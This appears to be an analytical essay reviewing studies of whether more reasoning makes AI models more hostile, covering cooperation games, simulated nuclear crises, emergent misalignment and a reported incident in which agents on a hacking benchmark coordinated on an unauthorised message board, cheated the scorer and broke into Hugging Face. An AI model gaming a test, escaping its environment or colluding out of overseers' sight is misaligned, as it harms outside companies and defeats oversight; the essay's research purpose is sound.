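Researchers can put an AI system through the same crisis hundreds of times, change one thing, and see whether it attacks more often, whereas historians cannot rerun September 1983 with a less thoughtful officer in Petrov's place. Most of these experiments use large language models, which learn to predict text from a vast amount of human writing. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of. They also train some models, known as reasoning models, to work through a problem in writing before answering.

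Researchers can make the same model answer immediately or after fifteen steps of reasoning, which changes how well it can think through a problem without changing what it learned in training. They can also retrain a model to behave worse without making it smarter. This lets them change I and D in the equation separately, which psychologists cannot do with people.

The separation isn't perfect. Human writing is full of greed, revenge and military strategy, so a model may pick up hostile habits before any experiment begins. Training rewards can add others, such as getting a high score by any means available, so we can't assume that D is zero in any language model. More reasoning is also not quite the same as more intelligence, just as extra time in an exam can improve a student's answers without making her more intelligent.

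### Cooperation in games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game with four players. Each starts with 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a project that doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. A contributor gets back only 50 of her own 100 points, so keeping them always earns her 50 more. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200 points, compared with 100 if they all keep their points.

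OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33 per cent when it first reasoned in 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions by more than half, although the request may have suggested that the first answer was wrong. Both results came from the same model, so differences in training cannot explain them.

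Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials of each game. The table shows how often each cooperated, first without and then with explicit reasoning.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
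| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, by 3 to 98 percentage points. The Claude pair had the smallest drop and was the only one that compared a single model with reasoning switched on and off. The others compared separately released models, so some of the difference between GPT-4o and o1 may come from how OpenAI trained them. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without explicit reasoning.

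The instructions did not tell the models to earn as many points as possible, but in one trial GPT-4o's list of reasoning steps ended with a reminder to ensure self-interest. Reasoning may have given it a selfish goal, or it may have learned to treat maximising its own points as the expected answer, since game theory textbooks usually assume that players want to do this. I find the second explanation more likely because the other steps compared the outcomes of contributing and keeping, and nothing in them implies that a player should care only about itself. Li and Shirado also cite work in which language models suggested cooperative choices when the instructions specified a concern for others.

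In a repeated version, groups of four played ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned about five times as much as groups of only o1, which cooperated about 20 per cent of the time throughout. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by taking advantage of its contributions, but everyone earned less as the number of o1 players rose. The higher scorers at Warwick, by contrast, learned to cooperate when they were likely to meet again. One possible reason is that Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, whereas the students knew how likely another round was.

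### More effort from the same model

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of a model play a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every player could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. If all seven shared one pool, each contributed token returned about 0.23 tokens to the contributor. Players could also choose a group in which members could pay to reward or punish each other.

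The four models without explicit reasoning contributed between 14 and 19 tokens on average. Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7, slightly more than people did in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens here, although it had rarely contributed in Li and Shirado's game. A model's behavior in one game therefore doesn't reliably predict its behavior in another.

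The study's best comparison is of a single reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report the contributions and actual earnings in the table. The figures in the third column follow from the rules, since each player gets 40 tokens if nobody contributes, and every contributed token adds 0.6 to the total.

| o3-mini's reasoning effort | Average contribution | Earnings per round if nobody punished | Actual earnings per round |
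|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 46.6 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 |

With more reasoning, o3-mini contributed more but earned less. The gap between what the players' contributions should have earned them and what they actually earned grew from about 2 tokens a round to about 11. Punishment must account for this gap, because it costs the punisher one token and the victim three, while a reward only moves one token from the giver to the receiver. At high effort, the players ended up with fewer tokens than if none of them had ever contributed or punished.

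Of these games, this one comes closest to showing that more reasoning makes a model do more harm. But the high-effort figures come from a single run, and GPT-4o-mini, which does no explicit reasoning, also lost about 7.5 tokens a round to punishment. All the models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people did the reverse. Punishment can also discourage free riders, so it need not reflect a wish to hurt anyone.

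In the test for a final goal of harm, players pay to destroy a partner's money and get nothing back. Li and Shirado's punishment games come closer to this test. In a game played only once, a model could pay 6 points to take 30 points away from another player. When the other player had taken points from a third player, GPT-4o did this in 98 per cent of trials and o1 in 59 per cent. When the other player had failed to return the model's own generosity, GPT-4o did it in 13 per cent of trials and o1 in 4 per cent.

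DeepSeek's reasoning model punished slightly more than the non-reasoning V3 on behalf of a third player, but less on its own behalf. If reasoning led to a wish to harm, all the reasoning models should have paid to punish more often. However, the player they could punish had always behaved badly, so these games measure a sense of fairness as well as any wish to harm. Li and Shirado describe o1 as withdrawing help from others rather than attacking them.

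### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated nuclear crises, which offer more ways to hurt people than games about points. The models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do, and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities.

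At least one side crossed Payne's threshold for using nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Claude crossed it in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. These figures may be slightly too high, because two of the steps above the threshold involve threatening or preparing a strike rather than carrying one out. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, when the simulation randomly replaced its choice with a more extreme one.

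None of the models chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. The most peaceful action they took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices. The failure to make concessions would be alarming in a real adviser, but the game's rules also encouraged it. The side that had escalated further gained territory, and a side won outright by gaining enough of it. Fighting wore down both armies, but the scoring had no penalty for civilian deaths. A player that cares only about winning such a game has little reason to make concessions.

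GPT-5.2 changed the most between scenarios. In its six games without a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold once and never won. In its eight games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six. In one game with a deadline, it was restrained for most of the game, then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes on turn 19 of a possible 20. It described these strikes as limited to military targets. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline fits the weak generator view, because a player has little future left to protect when a game is about to end. Payne suggests that training GPT-5.2 to give answers people approve of had made it restrained until it faced defeat, but he acknowledges that he can't prove this without access to its training.

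The scenarios with deadlines also had very different stories from those without, so we can't tell how much of the change the deadlines caused. In one scenario with a deadline, leaders were warned that the enemy was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that defeat would mean the end of their government and that they had to consider all options. The scenarios without deadlines concerned alliances and shifts in power. To separate the two influences, Payne would have to run the same story with and without a deadline.

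The study also can't show whether more reasoning makes a model more warlike, because all three models reasoned at length before every move and Payne did not include versions that answered immediately. The models differ in both ability and training, and 21 games are too few to separate the effects of the two.

### The effects of roles and wording

Payne gave the models leaders to play, one cautious and intellectual, the other unpredictable, cunning and fond of dramatic gestures. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, but the instructions had assigned it that reputation. Claude once justified a threat to destroy cities by citing its role as the aggressor and a line in the scenario saying that the opportunity might not come again. We learn very little from these statements about how the models would act outside their assigned roles.

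Payne replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style in either role. Since the models all had the same instructions, this is good evidence that they differ from each other, but it doesn't show how any of them would behave without those instructions. An action taken in a role can also still do harm, because a company could assign a role to a system that controls something real.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested wording more directly. It presented 76 crises to eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each model to recommend one of five actions, from no escalation to using nuclear weapons. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats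 rather than use. Gemini recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often.

These rates look far lower than Payne's, but his are per game rather than per answer. A model with an independent 5 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in 64 per cent of 20-turn games. The same tendency can therefore produce very different rates in the two studies.

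Jensen and colleagues sometimes added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as an option. Three of the eight models then recommended nuclear options more often. Seven of the models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. They may have been predicting what North Korea would do, or drawing on the way people write about it. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Changing the language or country doesn't make a model more intelligent, so these differences must come from what it learned in training.

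### Do more capable models develop goals of their own?

A stable preference for power would be more serious than an answer that changes with the wording. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) looked for stable preferences by asking models to choose between outcomes in many situations. If a model prefers A to B and B to C, it should also prefer A to C. When enough of its choices are consistent in this way, researchers can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. The study found that more capable models made more consistent choices, and concluded that models develop value systems as they become more capable.

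However, a model that always prefers saving more lives is as consistent as one that always prefers ending them, so greater consistency does not imply hostility. It also doesn't show that greater ability created the preferences. A stronger model may be better at understanding the questions and applying values it learned from human writing and training. If so, the finding fits the amplifier view, since the same values would affect the model's behavior more reliably.

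Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal stable preferences. Jensen and colleagues cite studies of opinion surveys in which models' answers changed with the wording and drifted towards random choice when researchers shuffled the options. In their own study, they shuffled the options each time, and a model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of escalation questions. Some of that variation may reflect close decisions rather than a lack of preferences, since a model may alternate between options it rates about equally. But a model that recommends a nuclear threat on one run and no escalation on the next does not have a firm goal of escalating.

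Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They divided a model's errors into bias, which pushes its answers in the same direction each time, and variance, which scatters them. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same mean squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

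In all the tasks and leading models tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. This counts against the idea that more reasoning reveals a hidden goal that the model pursues steadily. An erratic agent would also struggle to carry out a long attack, which requires many steps toward the same goal. The effect of model size varied between experiments.

But consistent errors can remain as common as before even when incoherent ones make up a larger share of the total. If bias stays at 4 while variance rises from 4 to 12, incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, yet the model pursues the wrong goal as much as before. The results are also compatible with those of *Utility Engineering*, because a model can state its preferences consistently and still act erratically in a long task. An erratic system could still do a great deal of damage by accident.

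### Hostile answers without greater ability

A model's values can get much worse without any gain in ability. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task emergent misalignment. It did not happen when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

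*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes later experiments that produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. The effect also appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, and even a very small adjustment to a model could cause it. The retrained models could still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the training had not just switched off their safeguards.

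Nothing in this training should make a model more intelligent, and bad medical advice, if anything, teaches it false information. These experiments raise D while leaving I roughly unchanged, which supports the view that ability and goals can vary separately. They can't show that greater ability never produces hostility, because the researchers didn't vary ability. They also mostly measure what models write, and a model that writes about enslaving humans may not try to do so when it controls a computer.

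The hostility probably comes from human writing. A model's training text describes many people, including fictional villains, who give reckless advice or hide flaws in their work, and training the model to imitate one of their habits may also teach it others. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was broad but uneven across questions. Measurements of a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well or badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. This suggests that the narrow training brought out tendencies the model already had, much as provocation brings out aggression in some people more than in others.

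### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents (models that can use computers and act on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents broke in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

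The investigator Ryan Greenblatt writes in a summary with the same title (2026) that OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they communicated through an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheating. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of them took part in the attack.

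The break-in fits instrumental aggression fairly well. The agents acted against a company that would have wanted to stop them, and they did so as a means to another goal. The harm fails the rough test for a final goal, because the agents would have had no obvious reason to break in if somebody had given them the scorer's code. But the break-in was closer to burglary than to assault, since nobody was physically hurt. It is also a borderline case because aggression requires an intent to harm, and the agents may have regarded the harm to Hugging Face as a side effect or not considered it at all.

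This case does count against Zador and LeCun's suggestion that an AI system needs a built-in desire to dominate before it becomes dangerous. The agents attacked a company because doing so might help them get a better score, much as Bostrom's agent might gather resources in order to calculate pi. They already had one important motive, though, because developers use rewards to train models to do well on tests. As with the robber who only wants money, the case fits the amplifier view if that motive counts as a hostile drive, and the weak generator view if it doesn't.

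The finding about motive is also less certain than the finding that the attack took place. noze reports that 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and even a genuine explanation may leave out what led an agent to act. Many of the agents on the message board didn't join the attack, and if they were copies of the same model, differences in what they read or were doing at the time may explain who took part.

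A single incident also can't show that greater ability made the agents more likely to attack. A weaker model with the same training might have tried to cheat just as often but failed to escape its test environment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from that number because we don't know how many times agents did similar work without trouble.

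METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved in such incidents and study their training data. With that access, these researchers could give the same test to models with similar training but different ability, then repeat it with a scorer the models already understood. If stronger models tried to break in more often, even after allowing for their greater success, that would suggest ability makes such attacks more likely. If the attempts stopped when the models already understood the scorer, that would confirm the break-in was only a means to an end.
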